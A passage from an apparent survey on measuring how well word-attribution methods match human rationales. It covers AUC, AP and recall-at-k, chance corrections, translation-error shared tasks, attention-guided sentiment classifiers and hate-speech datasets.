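With the labels corrected, the metrics still give conflicting results for Estonian, now about which of two attribution methods is better. Attention scores 0.09 higher than LIME on AUC, but LIME scores 0.13 higher on top-1 accuracy. They are almost equal on AP.

LIME is good at picking out one translation error but poor at ranking the other words. The top-ranked word has little effect on AUC. In a sentence of 20 words with 7 errors, a method that ranked an error first 65% of the time and ordered the other 19 words at random would have an average AUC of only 0.53. Its AP would be 0.49, compared with 0.44 for a fully random ranking. Ties at zero, which are common with LIME, would also pull its AUC towards 0.50.

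On Estonian, LIME would be better than attention for a tool that flags one suspicious word per sentence, but attention would probably be better for a translator who works down the list until every error is fixed. Integrated gradients beats both on all four metrics, so it is the best method for Estonian in either case. On Romanian, the best method depends on the metric. Attention leads integrated gradients on AUC (0.79 against 0.75) and narrowly on AP and R@K, but has lower top-1 accuracy (0.80 against 0.84).

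LIME's advantage over attention in top-1 accuracy is not very stable. Fomicheva and colleagues also trained a model to predict how much editing a translation needs, instead of its rating, and tested it on all Estonian sentences with at least one error. On that test, LIME and attention had almost the same top-1 accuracy, 0.59 and 0.58. On Romanian, LIME's top-1 accuracy in the main evaluation was only 0.40, just above chance.

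### Changing the sentences or the annotator

The study's appendix repeats the evaluation without the limit of 70 on the rating. The models and attribution methods are the same, but the test now includes better translations, which have fewer errors. For integrated gradients on Romanian:

| Sentences | Number | Error rate | AUC | AP | Random AP | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating below 70 | 438 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
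| At least one error | 714 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

AP falls by 0.07 and AUC by only 0.02. A reader who compared the two AP values without the random baselines could easily conclude that the attributions had become much worse. On Nepali, where the filter removed few sentences, AUC and AP are the same in both evaluations.

The share of marked words can also change while the translations stay the same. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, had six professional translators' corrections of the same Dutch machine translations. They scored each word by how much the translation model's confidence in it varied over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off. The scores were identical in all six comparisons, and only the labels differed:

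| Translator | Random AP | AP | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

AP is more than three times as high with the second translator's labels as with the first's, mostly because the second translator changed far more words. After correction, four of the six scores are between 0.17 and 0.19. The first translator's score is still much lower, so the number of changed words doesn't explain the whole gap. The first translator may also have left many words with high model uncertainty unchanged.

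These comparisons are possible only because both papers report random baselines. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports AUC and R@K for a similar task, explaining the scores of programs that grade a translation against a human reference, but it reports neither AP nor a random baseline. For one of these programs, the best method had almost the same AUC on Chinese–English (0.667) as on English–Russian (0.660), but its R@K was 0.380 on Chinese–English and 0.248 on English–Russian. The difference in R@K could come from a lower share of errors in the Russian translations or from a worse ranking near the top. Readers can't tell which from the table without the share of errors or a random R@K for each language pair.

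## The Eval4NLP 2021 shared task

The Eval4NLP 2021 competition on explaining translation ratings scored ten systems in four language pairs with AUC, AP and R@K, so its results show how often the three metrics disagree.

### Rules and entries

The translations were from Estonian and Romanian into English, from Russian into German and from German into Chinese. Three annotators worked on each set translated into English, and up to four on each of the others. They highlighted both the errors and the source words that had caused them. A word that the translation left out can only be marked in the source.

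Six teams took part, and one of them entered two systems:

- IST-Unbabel used attention weights from models trained on sentence ratings. Its supervised entry also learned from word-level error labels.
- CUNI-Prague trained on word-level labels too.
- NICT-Kyoto made its own word-level labels by comparing machine translations with human ones.
- Gringham gave high scores to words that had no close match in the other language.
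- CLIP-UMD averaged LIME's scores with those of a model that detects differences in meaning.
- HeyTUDa combined several gradient and perturbation methods, and scored only the translated words.

The shared task had three baselines. The first gave each word a random score. The second applied LIME to TransQuest, a model that predicts sentence ratings. The third applied SHAP to a quality measure called XMoverScore. SHAP masks many combinations of words and averages each word's effect.

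The teams also converted subword scores to word scores differently. Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) report in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task* that summing a word's subword scores worked better than taking their mean or maximum. CUNI-Prague kept only the first subword's score.

The organisers computed each metric for each sentence and averaged it over the sentences that had a rationale. They then ranked the ten systems on each metric and used the mean of each system's three ranks to determine the final ranking.

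### Where the metrics disagree

All three metrics put the same entry first on translated words in every language pair: IST-Unbabel's supervised entry for Estonian and NICT-Kyoto for the other three. The disagreements are further down. These are four of them, all on translated words:

| Language pair | System | AUC | AP | R@K | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | IST-Unbabel | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
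| Estonian–English | Gringham | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| Russian–German | IST-Unbabel | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| Russian–German | Gringham | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 4.3 |
| German–Chinese | IST-Unbabel | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| German–Chinese | IST-Unbabel, supervised | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Romanian–English | LIME baseline | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 7.7 |
| Romanian–English | HeyTUDa | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 7.7 |

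On Estonian, Gringham ranks more pairs of words correctly, but IST-Unbabel places more of the translation errors near the top of its ranking. This may be because English articles have no counterpart in Estonian, so Gringham's method could give a correct "the" a high score for lacking a match.

In the German–Chinese result, training on word labels from other languages helps with a new language according to AUC, but not according to AP or R@K.

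Comparing each system with every other system in the same language pair gives 180 comparisons on translated words and 144 on source words. The table counts how often two metrics rank the two systems in opposite orders, leaving out ties in the printed scores.

| Metrics | Translated words (180) | Source words (144) | Total (324) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and AP | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| AUC and R@K | 8 | 3 | 11 |
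| AP and R@K | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Reversals are rare overall because many comparisons are between a strong system and a weak one. They are more common between systems with similar scores. If the systems are sorted by AP on translated words, AUC reverses the order of 6 of the 36 neighbouring pairs. The LIME baseline is involved in 8 of the 13 reversals between AUC and AP, including all 5 on source words.

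The published significance tests don't show whether any of these reversals is significant. Fomicheva and colleagues used paired t-tests to mark, for each metric, the entries that no other entry significantly outperformed. This identifies the leaders, but every reversal is between systems well behind the leader. For a rough estimate on Estonian, if the difference in AUC between Gringham and IST-Unbabel has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentences, its mean over the 718 sentences has a standard error of about 0.007. The gap of 0.02 could then be from one to four standard errors, depending on rounding.

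### Checking the random baseline

The random baseline's scores are worth checking because the random row in an earlier preprint on translation errors actually contained LIME's scores. The Estonian set has 1,000 translations with 19,576 words, 18% of them marked, and all the marks are in 718 sentences. If sentences with and without marks are equally long, a sentence with marks has about 20 words, 5 of them marked. The exact formula for chance AP gives 0.35 for such a sentence, close to the random baseline's score of 0.36.

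| Translated words | Words per sentence | Marked words | Predicted AP | Reported AP | Predicted R@K | Reported R@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 19.6 | 4.9 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Romanian–English | 17.8 | 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Russian–German | 24.4 | 5.7 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| German–Chinese | 19.2 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

All the predictions are within 0.02 of the reported scores, so these rows look random. The published rationale share of 18% for Estonian would have given a chance R@K of only 0.18, because that share includes the perfect translations that the evaluation left out.

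### A baseline both below and above chance

On Romanian source words, the LIME baseline has a lower AUC than the random baseline (0.48 against 0.50) but a higher AP (0.35 against 0.28) and R@K (0.24 against 0.15).

A ranking that is good at the top but poor further down can produce this pattern. Suppose a source sentence has 17 words, 3 of them marked, and a method ranks the marked words 1st, 12th and 15th. The first has no unmarked words above it, the second has 10 and the third has 12. So 22 of the 42 pairs of marked and unmarked words are misordered, and AUC is 0.48. AP is (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/15)/3 = 0.46, and R@3 is 0.33.

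| Ranking | AUC | AP | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed sentence | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Chance for that sentence | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| LIME on Romanian source words | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Random baseline on the same words | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

AUC in the example is below 0.50 because two of the three marked words are near the bottom. If a marked word came first and the other 16 words were in random order, AUC would average 0.67. LIME's AP and R@K are lower than in the example, presumably because LIME puts a marked word first in only some of the sentences.

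LIME's signed scores could be one reason the remainder is poor. The organisers reversed the signs so that words that lower the predicted quality rank first. If the model treats a mistranslated name as a sign of a good translation, that name goes to the bottom of the ranking.

The evidence that the top of the ranking is good is stronger than the evidence that the AUC is below chance. Over 665 sentences of this kind, the mean AUC of a random ranking has a standard error of about 0.008, so 0.48 is only two or three standard errors below 0.5. The 0.07 lead in AP is much larger than would be expected by chance.

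LIME does worse than random on all three metrics for translated words in Russian–German, with an AUC of 0.40, an AP of 0.26 and an R@K of 0.16. Reversing its ranking of these words would give an AUC of 0.60, above the SHAP baseline's 0.52.

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) found more reversals against the same baseline. Its method translated each source sentence word by word with a dictionary, scored the machine translation against the result using METEOR, a word-overlap metric, and explained that score with SHAP. On Romanian–English, this crude method beat LIME on AUC (0.75 to 0.63) but lost on AP (0.49 to 0.52) and R@K (0.34 to 0.42).

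### Averaging the ranks

AP and R@K almost always agree, so averaging the ranks from all three metrics gives the top of the token ranking about twice the weight of AUC. The original call for entries, Eval4NLP's *Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021), listed AUC and AUPRC as the main metrics and did not mention R@K. Averaging only the AUC and AP ranks would have changed some results. Gringham would have tied with IST-Unbabel on Estonian and finished ahead of it on Russian–German, and IST-Unbabel's two entries would have tied on German–Chinese.

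The order of two systems by mean rank also depends on which other teams take part. On Russian–German, Gringham and IST-Unbabel tie at 4.3 because CUNI-Prague's AUC of 0.76 falls between Gringham's 0.79 and IST-Unbabel's 0.75. Gringham is therefore two places ahead on AUC, which offsets being one place behind on each of the other metrics. Without CUNI-Prague, Gringham would be only one place ahead on AUC, and IST-Unbabel would have the better mean rank, 3.3 against 3.7. One team did withdraw after the competition, and the published ranking differs slightly from the one on the competition website.

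Ranks also ignore the size of the gap between entries. NICT-Kyoto's lead of 0.13 in AUC on Russian–German counts as one place, and so does the lead of 0.01 that IST-Unbabel's supervised entry has over Gringham. An average of chance-corrected scores would keep that information and wouldn't depend on the other entrants, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each metric.

### Comparing systems sentence by sentence

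Fomicheva and colleagues saw a different problem with their ranking. A mean over sentences ignores how often one system beats another, so they proposed using the Bradley–Terry model in future. Each system gets a strength λ, and the probability that system A beats system B on a random sentence is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The strengths are chosen to best fit the observed wins.

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made this proposal in *Better than Average*. They argue that a few unusual test cases can determine a mean, whereas Bradley–Terry depends on which system wins more often. In their analysis of 296 comparisons of language systems, the choice between mean, median and Bradley–Terry changed the top-ranked system about 30% of the time.

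*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* applied the method to the Eval4NLP entries and measured how many pairs of systems changed order:

| Metric | Pairs that the mean and Bradley–Terry order differently |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0–9% |
| AP | 2–14% |
| R@K | 13–38% |

The ranges cover both source and translated words in all four language pairs. The paper says the R@K figures are high because R@K relies on recall, while AUC and AP take both precision and recall into account. That explanation is doubtful, because R@K equals precision at the same cutoff and AUC doesn't use precision. A more likely reason is that R@K can take only a few values in a short sentence. With three marked words it can be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so there are many ties, and a single word can decide a win.

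For example, suppose ten sentences each have three marked words, and one system finds two more of them than another in four sentences and one fewer in the other six. Its mean R@K is 0.07 higher, but it loses six of the ten comparisons. The mean is more useful to a translator looking for errors because it favors the system that finds more of them, in this case two more in total.

Bradley–Terry can also give odd results when comparing several systems. For R@K on translated words in German–Chinese, it ranked an IST-Unbabel entry first and a NICT-Kyoto entry fifth. Yet the NICT-Kyoto entry beat nine of its ten competitors head to head, including the IST-Unbabel entry. The paper recommends reporting both the mean and Bradley–Terry.

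Outliers matter less for these metrics than for unbounded ones, since every sentence scores between 0 and 1. Comparing systems sentence by sentence is still useful for testing whether a gap between them is real, but it can't resolve a conflict between AUC and AP, because wins would be counted separately under each metric.

### WMT 2022 chooses recall

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran a similar competition the following year, with R@K as the primary metric and AUC and AP as secondary ones. Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) explain in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* that they used a single main metric to avoid confusion and possible side effects of combining three, and chose R@K because it "seemed to help discriminate best" between the Eval4NLP entries.

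The Eval4NLP results partly support the second reason. On translated words, the gap between the best and worst entries is largest for R@K in every language pair. For Romanian, it is 0.40, against 0.37 for AP and 0.27 for AUC. But the advantage over AP is small, and the Bradley–Terry results suggest that R@K is less stable.

Three teams competed in nine language pairs. IST-Unbabel had the highest R@K in seven pairs, and HW-TSC, a team from Huawei, had the highest in two. After a correction for multiple tests, IST-Unbabel won four pairs, HW-TSC won two and the other three were undecided. Ranking by AUC instead of R@K would have changed the leader in one pair, English–Japanese, where HW-TSC had the higher AUC (0.651 to 0.641) and IST-Unbabel had the higher R@K (0.466 to 0.462), though the difference in R@K was not significant.

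On English–Marathi, LIME again scored below chance on one metric and above it on another. Its AUC was 0.479, against 0.489 for random scores, but its R@K was 0.194, against 0.167. The difference in R@K wasn't significant either.

R@K, the single primary metric, needs a correction for chance, as AP does, before it can be used to compare language pairs. The table uses the same correction as for AP in the previous section, with the random baseline's R@K as the chance level.

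| Language pair | Highest R@K | Random R@K | Corrected R@K | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto–English | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.26 | 0.716 |
| Khmer–English | 0.686 | 0.565 | 0.28 | 0.720 |
| English–Czech | 0.561 | 0.363 | 0.31 | 0.725 |
| English–Japanese | 0.466 | 0.336 | 0.20 | 0.651 |
| English–Russian | 0.390 | 0.148 | 0.28 | 0.747 |
| Chinese–English | 0.379 | 0.093 | 0.32 | 0.785 |
| English–German | 0.365 | 0.124 | 0.28 | 0.776 |
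| English–Marathi | 0.317 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.667 |
| English–Yoruba | 0.234 | 0.144 | 0.11 | 0.671 |

Pashto has the highest R@K mainly because more than 60% of its words are errors. Chinese–English is sixth by R@K but first by corrected R@K and AUC.

Zerva and colleagues suggest that systems with better sentence ratings also highlight errors better, because the winners did well at both on Khmer and badly at both on Yoruba. But on Chinese–English, where AUC for finding errors was highest, IST-Unbabel's sentence ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ratings.

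### Word-level translation errors in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on translation errors often uses neither AUC nor R@K. Sarti and colleagues evaluated their measures of model uncertainty with AP and the best F1 across all thresholds. The AP of their random baseline equals the share of marked tokens, which suggests that they pooled tokens instead of averaging over sentences.

The best-threshold F1 has a high chance level. If humans marked a share p of the tokens, selecting every token gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In a set of Wikipedia translations where p was 34%, this formula gives 0.51, and random scores got 0.50. The best method had an F1 of only 0.55, while its AP of 0.56 was well above the random 0.34.

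The study also shows that a yes-or-no output can lower a system's AP. XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations, normally labels each token as an error or not, which ties all the tokens within each class. On the Wikipedia translations, the larger of its two versions had an AP of 0.43 with these labels, lower than the 0.47 of the best uncertainty method, which needs no error annotations. When Sarti and colleagues used the model's error probabilities as scores instead, its AP rose to 0.56.

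Ties also affect the comparison with people. On another dataset, Sarti and colleagues scored each human editor's changes against those of five other editors. XCOMET's probabilities had a higher AP than the average editor (0.33 vs. 0.28) but a lower best F1 (0.37 vs. 0.41). AP puts people at a disadvantage because an editor either changes a word or doesn't, so F1 is the fairer comparison.

Many newer systems don't score every token. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) distinguishes models that label each token, such as XCOMET, from language models that generate a list of errors. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's entry to WMT 2025, which is the second kind. It outputs the incorrect phrases as text, with the severity of each error, so AUC and AP have no token ranking to evaluate.

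Researchers usually score such output by its overlap with the human annotations. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) follows the WMT 2025 rules and computes F1 over characters, with half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) matches whole error spans. It pools the counts over all texts because averaging over texts can overstate the performance of systems that miss many errors.

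The choice of overlap measure can also matter. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which studied errors in translations of Arabic dialects, found that widening the predicted spans improved the competition's score by 0.0090 but a stricter matching score by only 0.0019. It used AUC only to test whether agreement between models could separate real errors from false alarms. The AUC was 0.70 to 0.74, which the paper judged too weak for filtering errors by agreement alone.

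## Sentiment classifiers trained to agree with rationales

The translation studies used human marks only to test attributions. Researchers can also train a classifier on such marks by adding a loss term that penalises attributions for departing from the rationale. This is called explanation regularisation, and it aims to make the model rely on the words people consider relevant. To test whether it does, Ferreira and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers to bring one method's attributions closer to the rationales, then checked whether other methods' attributions had also moved closer.

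### The training setup

The joint version of the training minimises

classification loss + λ × explanation loss,

where the explanation loss is the mean absolute difference between the attributions and the rationale, and λ sets its weight. Three methods served as the guided one:

- Attention uses the weights in the network's last layer.
- Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers.
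- Input-times-gradient multiplies each token's representation by its gradient.

Three more methods were too slow for training, so Ferreira and colleagues used them only as checks. These were ALTI, which tracks how each layer mixes information between tokens, and DecompX with and without the final classification layer. For methods with signed scores, the team ranked tokens by absolute value.

The training data came from SST-2, which contains the positive and negative snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 6,920 for training and 872 for development. The treebank's annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase, and a heuristic from Carton and colleagues turns the strongly rated phrases into a rationale. The researchers used two other datasets to test whether the effects carried over to new kinds of text. Movies has 399 film reviews, with 786 tokens on average. ALTI and DecompX needed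 too much time or memory for reviews this long, so Movies has results for only three methods. Yelp-50 has 50 short business reviews. A language model annotated them, and the researchers corrected the annotations.

In joint training, the explanation loss can stay high if that helps classification. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also ran a constrained version, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a fixed bound. They set the bound by training a few models on the explanation loss alone. Each joint or constrained result is an average over 15 training runs with different random seeds.

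The paper reports AUC, AP and recall at k as percentages, so an AUC of 50 is chance level. The recall scores appear to be R@K, since a small fixed k would give recall close to zero on the long reviews.

### Attention changes and most other methods don't

The table shows the scores on SST-2 development data before and after joint training with attention as the guided method.

| Attribution method | AUC | AP | R@K |
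|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (guided) | 35.6 → 78.6 | 39.8 → 76.7 | 32.0 → 67.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 → 27.9 | 35.6 → 35.7 | 28.0 → 28.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 → 50.6 | 50.7 → 50.5 | 42.7 → 42.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 → 64.5 | 61.2 → 64.1 | 52.3 → 55.5 |
| DecompX with classification layer | 58.5 → 58.4 | 59.8 → 59.5 | 51.4 → 51.2 |
| DecompX without it | 57.5 → 57.8 | 58.3 → 58.0 | 50.4 → 50.3 |

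On all three metrics, attention improves greatly, ALTI improves slightly, and the other four methods change by at most 0.3 points.

A comparison that doesn't use the rationales supports the same conclusion. Ferreira and colleagues measured how similarly two models rank the tokens of a sentence, using Kendall's rank correlation. For attention, the correlation was 0.57 between two ordinary models with different seeds, but −0.06 between an ordinary model and a guided one. For rollout, the two figures were 0.84 and 0.85.

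They conclude that the model is "hacking" the explanation loss. By the last layer, each token's representation already contains information about the other tokens, so the model can put its final attention on the marked words and still use information from the unmarked ones. The scores for individual layers support this. Attention's AUC rose from 36 to 79 in the last layer and from 37 to 45 in the one before it, but hardly changed in earlier layers.

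Rollout is harder to align with the rationales this way because it depends on every layer. Joint training with rollout as the guided method raised rollout's AUC only from 27.9 to 28.7. Constrained training raised it to 89.1 and also changed the other methods' scores. DecompX without the classification layer rose from 57.5 to 81.3 on AUC, from 58.3 to 77.0 on AP and from 50.4 to 67.9 on R@K.

Constrained rollout guidance lowered the classifier's F1 from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST-2 test data and from 91.0 to 89.6 on Movies. Joint attention guidance, which left most attributions largely unchanged, had the highest F1 on Movies, 93.1. So the models that relied more on marked words did not perform best on new text.

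### Long reviews, where AUC and AP part ways

The paper's main text reports only AUC and leaves AP and R@K to an appendix. This makes little difference for the unguided methods, but it matters more for attention itself on the long film reviews. The scores below for those reviews are means and standard deviations over seeds.

| Training | AUC | AP | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 70.0 ± 2.5 | 27.7 ± 2.2 | 28.2 ± 2.7 |
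| Joint attention guidance | 74.6 ± 2.0 | 34.9 ± 2.9 | 35.3 ± 2.9 |
| Constrained attention guidance | 68.8 ± 1.6 | 31.7 ± 1.6 | 32.6 ± 1.4 |
| Explanation loss alone | 61.0 ± 2.4 | 25.6 ± 0.6 | 27.4 ± 0.3 |

By AUC, constrained guidance makes attention slightly less plausible than no guidance. By AP and R@K, it makes attention more plausible.

If about 20% of the tokens in a 786-token review are marked, about 157 are marked and 629 are not. The 4.4-point increase in R@K then means that about seven more marked tokens are in the top 157. The 1.2-point decrease in AUC means that the average marked token has about eight more unmarked tokens ranked above it. Both can happen if some marked tokens move into the top 157 and others fall further down the ranking.

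The pattern is stronger when models are trained on the explanation loss alone. AUC falls by 9.0 points, which puts about 57 more unmarked tokens above the average marked one, while AP falls by 2.1 points and R@K by only 0.8, or about one token. These models were never trained to classify reviews, but learning which words in short snippets tend to be marked seems to be enough to find the more obvious sentiment words in a long review. AUC may fall because the training target is zero for every unmarked token, so training does not reward the model for ranking a less obvious sentiment word above an irrelevant one once both have almost no attention.

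For a tool that highlights words, constrained guidance improves on no guidance, although the AUC scores alone don't show this. Joint guidance would still be the better choice because it scores highest on all three metrics.

On Yelp-50, constrained attention guidance raises AUC from 51.9 to 76.0, AP from 28.5 to 56.4 and R@K from 23.2 to 50.9.

### Are the disagreements larger than the variation between seeds?

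A standard deviation over seeds measures how much individual training runs vary. The mean of 15 runs varies less, and the standard error of the difference between two such means is √[(s₁² + s₂²)/15], where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For the AUC of attention on Movies, this is √[(2.5² + 1.6²)/15] = 0.8.

The last column of the next table gives the chance that a researcher who trained just one model of each kind would see the metric move in the opposite direction. It assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds.

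| Metric | Change with constrained attention guidance | Standard error | Chance of the opposite result from one pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | −1.2 | 0.8 | 34% |
| AP | +4.0 | 0.7 | 7% |
| R@K | +4.4 | 0.8 | 7% |

The decrease in AUC is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to the choice of seeds. The increases in AP and R@K are more than five standard errors. The evidence therefore supports a clear gain near the top of the ranking and no clear change in AUC, so the metrics disagree less than their means suggest.

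The results for the explanation loss alone probably come from only three seeds, the number Ferreira and colleagues used when setting the bounds. Even so, the 9.0-point drop in AUC is about six standard errors. The 0.8-point drop in R@K is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

The same appendix contains a reversal that seed variation can't easily explain. It involves the two constrained models with rollout or input-times-gradient as the guided method, each judged on Movies by its own guided attributions:

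| Guided method | AUC | AP | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 62.8 ± 1.3 | 26.1 ± 0.8 | 26.6 ± 1.0 |
| Input-times-gradient | 61.6 ± 0.8 | 26.6 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 0.8 |

Rollout leads by 1.2 points on AUC. The uncertain decrease above was the same size, but the runs vary less here, so this lead is about three standard errors. Input-times-gradient leads by 1.6 points on R@K, nearly five standard errors. Its 0.5-point lead on AP is less certain, with a standard error of 0.3.

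Seed variation is only one source of uncertainty. Every run was scored on the same 399 reviews, and a different set of reviews might shift all the runs together. This is a bigger concern for Yelp-50, which has only 50 texts, even with 15 seeds. The separate standard deviations for AUC and AP also don't show whether the two scores move together from run to run. To show that, researchers would need to publish the scores for each run, and preferably for each text.

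### What an AUC below 50 means

Before any guidance, attention has an AUC of 35.6 on SST-2 and rollout has 27.9, both far worse than random. Rollout's AUC means that it ranks the marked token above the unmarked one in only 28% of pairs.

Chance can't explain an AUC this low. Random scores on 872 sentences of about 25 tokens each would give a mean AUC with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Rollout is 22 points below 50, and its standard deviation over seeds is only 1.1. It tends to score unmarked tokens higher than marked ones. One likely cause is that attention often concentrates on punctuation and function words, which carry little sentiment.

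An inverted ranking still contains information about the rationale. Sorting rollout's scores from low to high would give an AUC of 72.1, higher than any of the six methods reaches without guidance. But the inversion doesn't carry over to other texts. On Movies, the same models have an AUC of 49.6 for rollout and 70.0 for attention. Reversing attention's ranking would raise its AUC to 64.4 on SST-2 but lower it to 30.0 on Movies. Choosing the direction separately for each dataset would use the human marks to improve the score they are meant to test.

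The main result is that joint guidance raises attention's score on SST-2 by 43 points, but because of the inversion, the first 14.4 of those points only bring it up to chance.

An inversion is harder to notice in AP because AP's chance level isn't fixed. Rollout's AP of 35.6 on SST-2 looks better than attention's 27.7 on Movies, although attention ranks 70% of the pairs correctly on Movies and rollout only 28% on SST-2. In a sentence with 25 tokens, 10 of them marked, a random ranking has an average AP of 47 and the worst possible ranking gets 25, so 35.6 would be well below chance.

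### Is input-times-gradient more plausible on snippets or long reviews?

Without guidance, input-times-gradient has these scores:

| Dataset | AUC | AP | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| Movies | 58.1 | 22.6 | 22.8 |

The classifier agrees better with human rationales on the long reviews when measured by AUC, but seems more than twice as good on the snippets when measured by AP. To interpret the AP scores, we need to know what share of the tokens in each dataset is marked as rationale, and the published figures leave both shares somewhat uncertain.

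For SST-2, Carton and colleagues report a share of 34.6%, counting space-separated tokens. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, report 46% for rationales made with the same heuristic. Splitting words into subwords may explain part of the gap if the marked words tend to have more pieces.

For Movies, the share depends on which reviews are counted. Ferreira and colleagues pooled ERASER's development and test reviews, which were annotated differently. DeYoung and colleagues report figures that give a share of 7.45% for 150 development reviews and 19.1% for another 50 that were marked exhaustively. All the test reviews were marked exhaustively. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) gives a share of 31% for Movies, which appears to describe the test set. Combining these figures gives about 20% for the pooled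 reviews. The share is much higher in the test half, so an equally good ranking would usually get a much higher AP on a test review than on a development review.

The scores provide a rough check on the rationale share, because a method with an AUC near 50 should usually have an R@K near chance, which equals that share. On Movies, rollout has an AUC of 49.6 and an R@K of 16.6, which suggests a share of about 17%. On SST-2, after training on the explanation loss for attention alone, input-times-gradient and both versions of DecompX have AUCs of 52 to 53 and R@Ks of about 44, which suggests a share of about 42%, between the two published values.

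The next table corrects for chance in the same way as for the translation errors, with scores multiplied by 100. The exact formula gives chance AP for texts of 25 and 786 tokens.

| Dataset | Assumed rationale share | Chance AP | AP | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 35% (published) | 42 | 50.7 | 15 |
| SST-2 | 46% (published) | 52 | 50.7 | −3 |
| SST-2 | 42% (estimated from the scores) | 49 | 50.7 | 4 |
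| Movies | 20% (from published shares) | 21 | 22.6 | 2 |
| Movies | 17% (estimated from the scores) | 18 | 22.6 | 6 |

Input-times-gradient still looks better on the snippets with the lower published share for SST-2, but with the higher one it is slightly below chance there and looks better on the long reviews. The estimates from the scores put the two datasets close together, at 4 and 6. In every case, most of the original 28-point gap in AP comes from the difference in chance levels.

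The 7.4-point gap in AUC doesn't have this problem, since chance is 50 for both datasets. It is also much larger than the standard deviations over seeds, which are about 1.5. But a higher AUC on Movies doesn't mean a reader would see better highlights. The R@K of 22.8 is at most about six points above chance, and most of the top-ranked words in a long review are unmarked. The higher AUC may come from words that are easy to rank low, like the added plot summary in the constructed review.

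### Random marks can help too

Later studies have examined why attention guidance sometimes improves classification while leaving most attributions unchanged. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models with and without rationales to guide their attention. BERT, an early Transformer model, did better on text from new domains when trained with rationales, but the benefit was inconsistent across tasks and models.

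Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a comparison that earlier work lacked by guiding attention towards random tokens instead of the ones humans had marked. This often improved classification just as much. They suggest that guidance hinders overfitting by adding noise to the training. In one test they shuffled the labels, so that a model could only memorise them. The unguided models eventually began to overfit, but models guided by human or random marks did not.

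Human marks were more useful when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in a quarter of 500 film reviews so that exclamation marks went with positive reviews and question marks with negative ones. They tested the models on reviews with the pattern reversed. With one of the loss functions, DeBERTa (a successor to BERT) had an F1 of 0.73 when guided by human marks, 0.52 when guided by random ones and 0.51 with no guidance.

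They also calculated SHAP attributions, which did not follow the changes in attention. This agrees with the main result on SST-2. However, they measured agreement with the rationales by AUC alone, citing Ferreira and colleagues as precedent. Reporting AP or R@K for the SHAP scores would show whether AUC failed to detect a change near the top of the ranking, as it did for attention on the long film reviews.

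## New explanation methods tested in 2025 and 2026

Researchers often support a new attribution method by showing that it agrees with human rationales better than older methods do. Two papers from January 2026 do this for ExpNet and LIME-LLM. They test the methods on the same three tasks but emphasise different metrics, and neither method leads on every metric.

### Rationales for hate speech, sentiment and grammar

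*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23.4 tokens, so one annotator's rationale covers about 23% of a post. The combined marks of several annotators cover a larger share.

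The annotations are noisy. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a model disagreed with the label and found 335 of these cases problematic.

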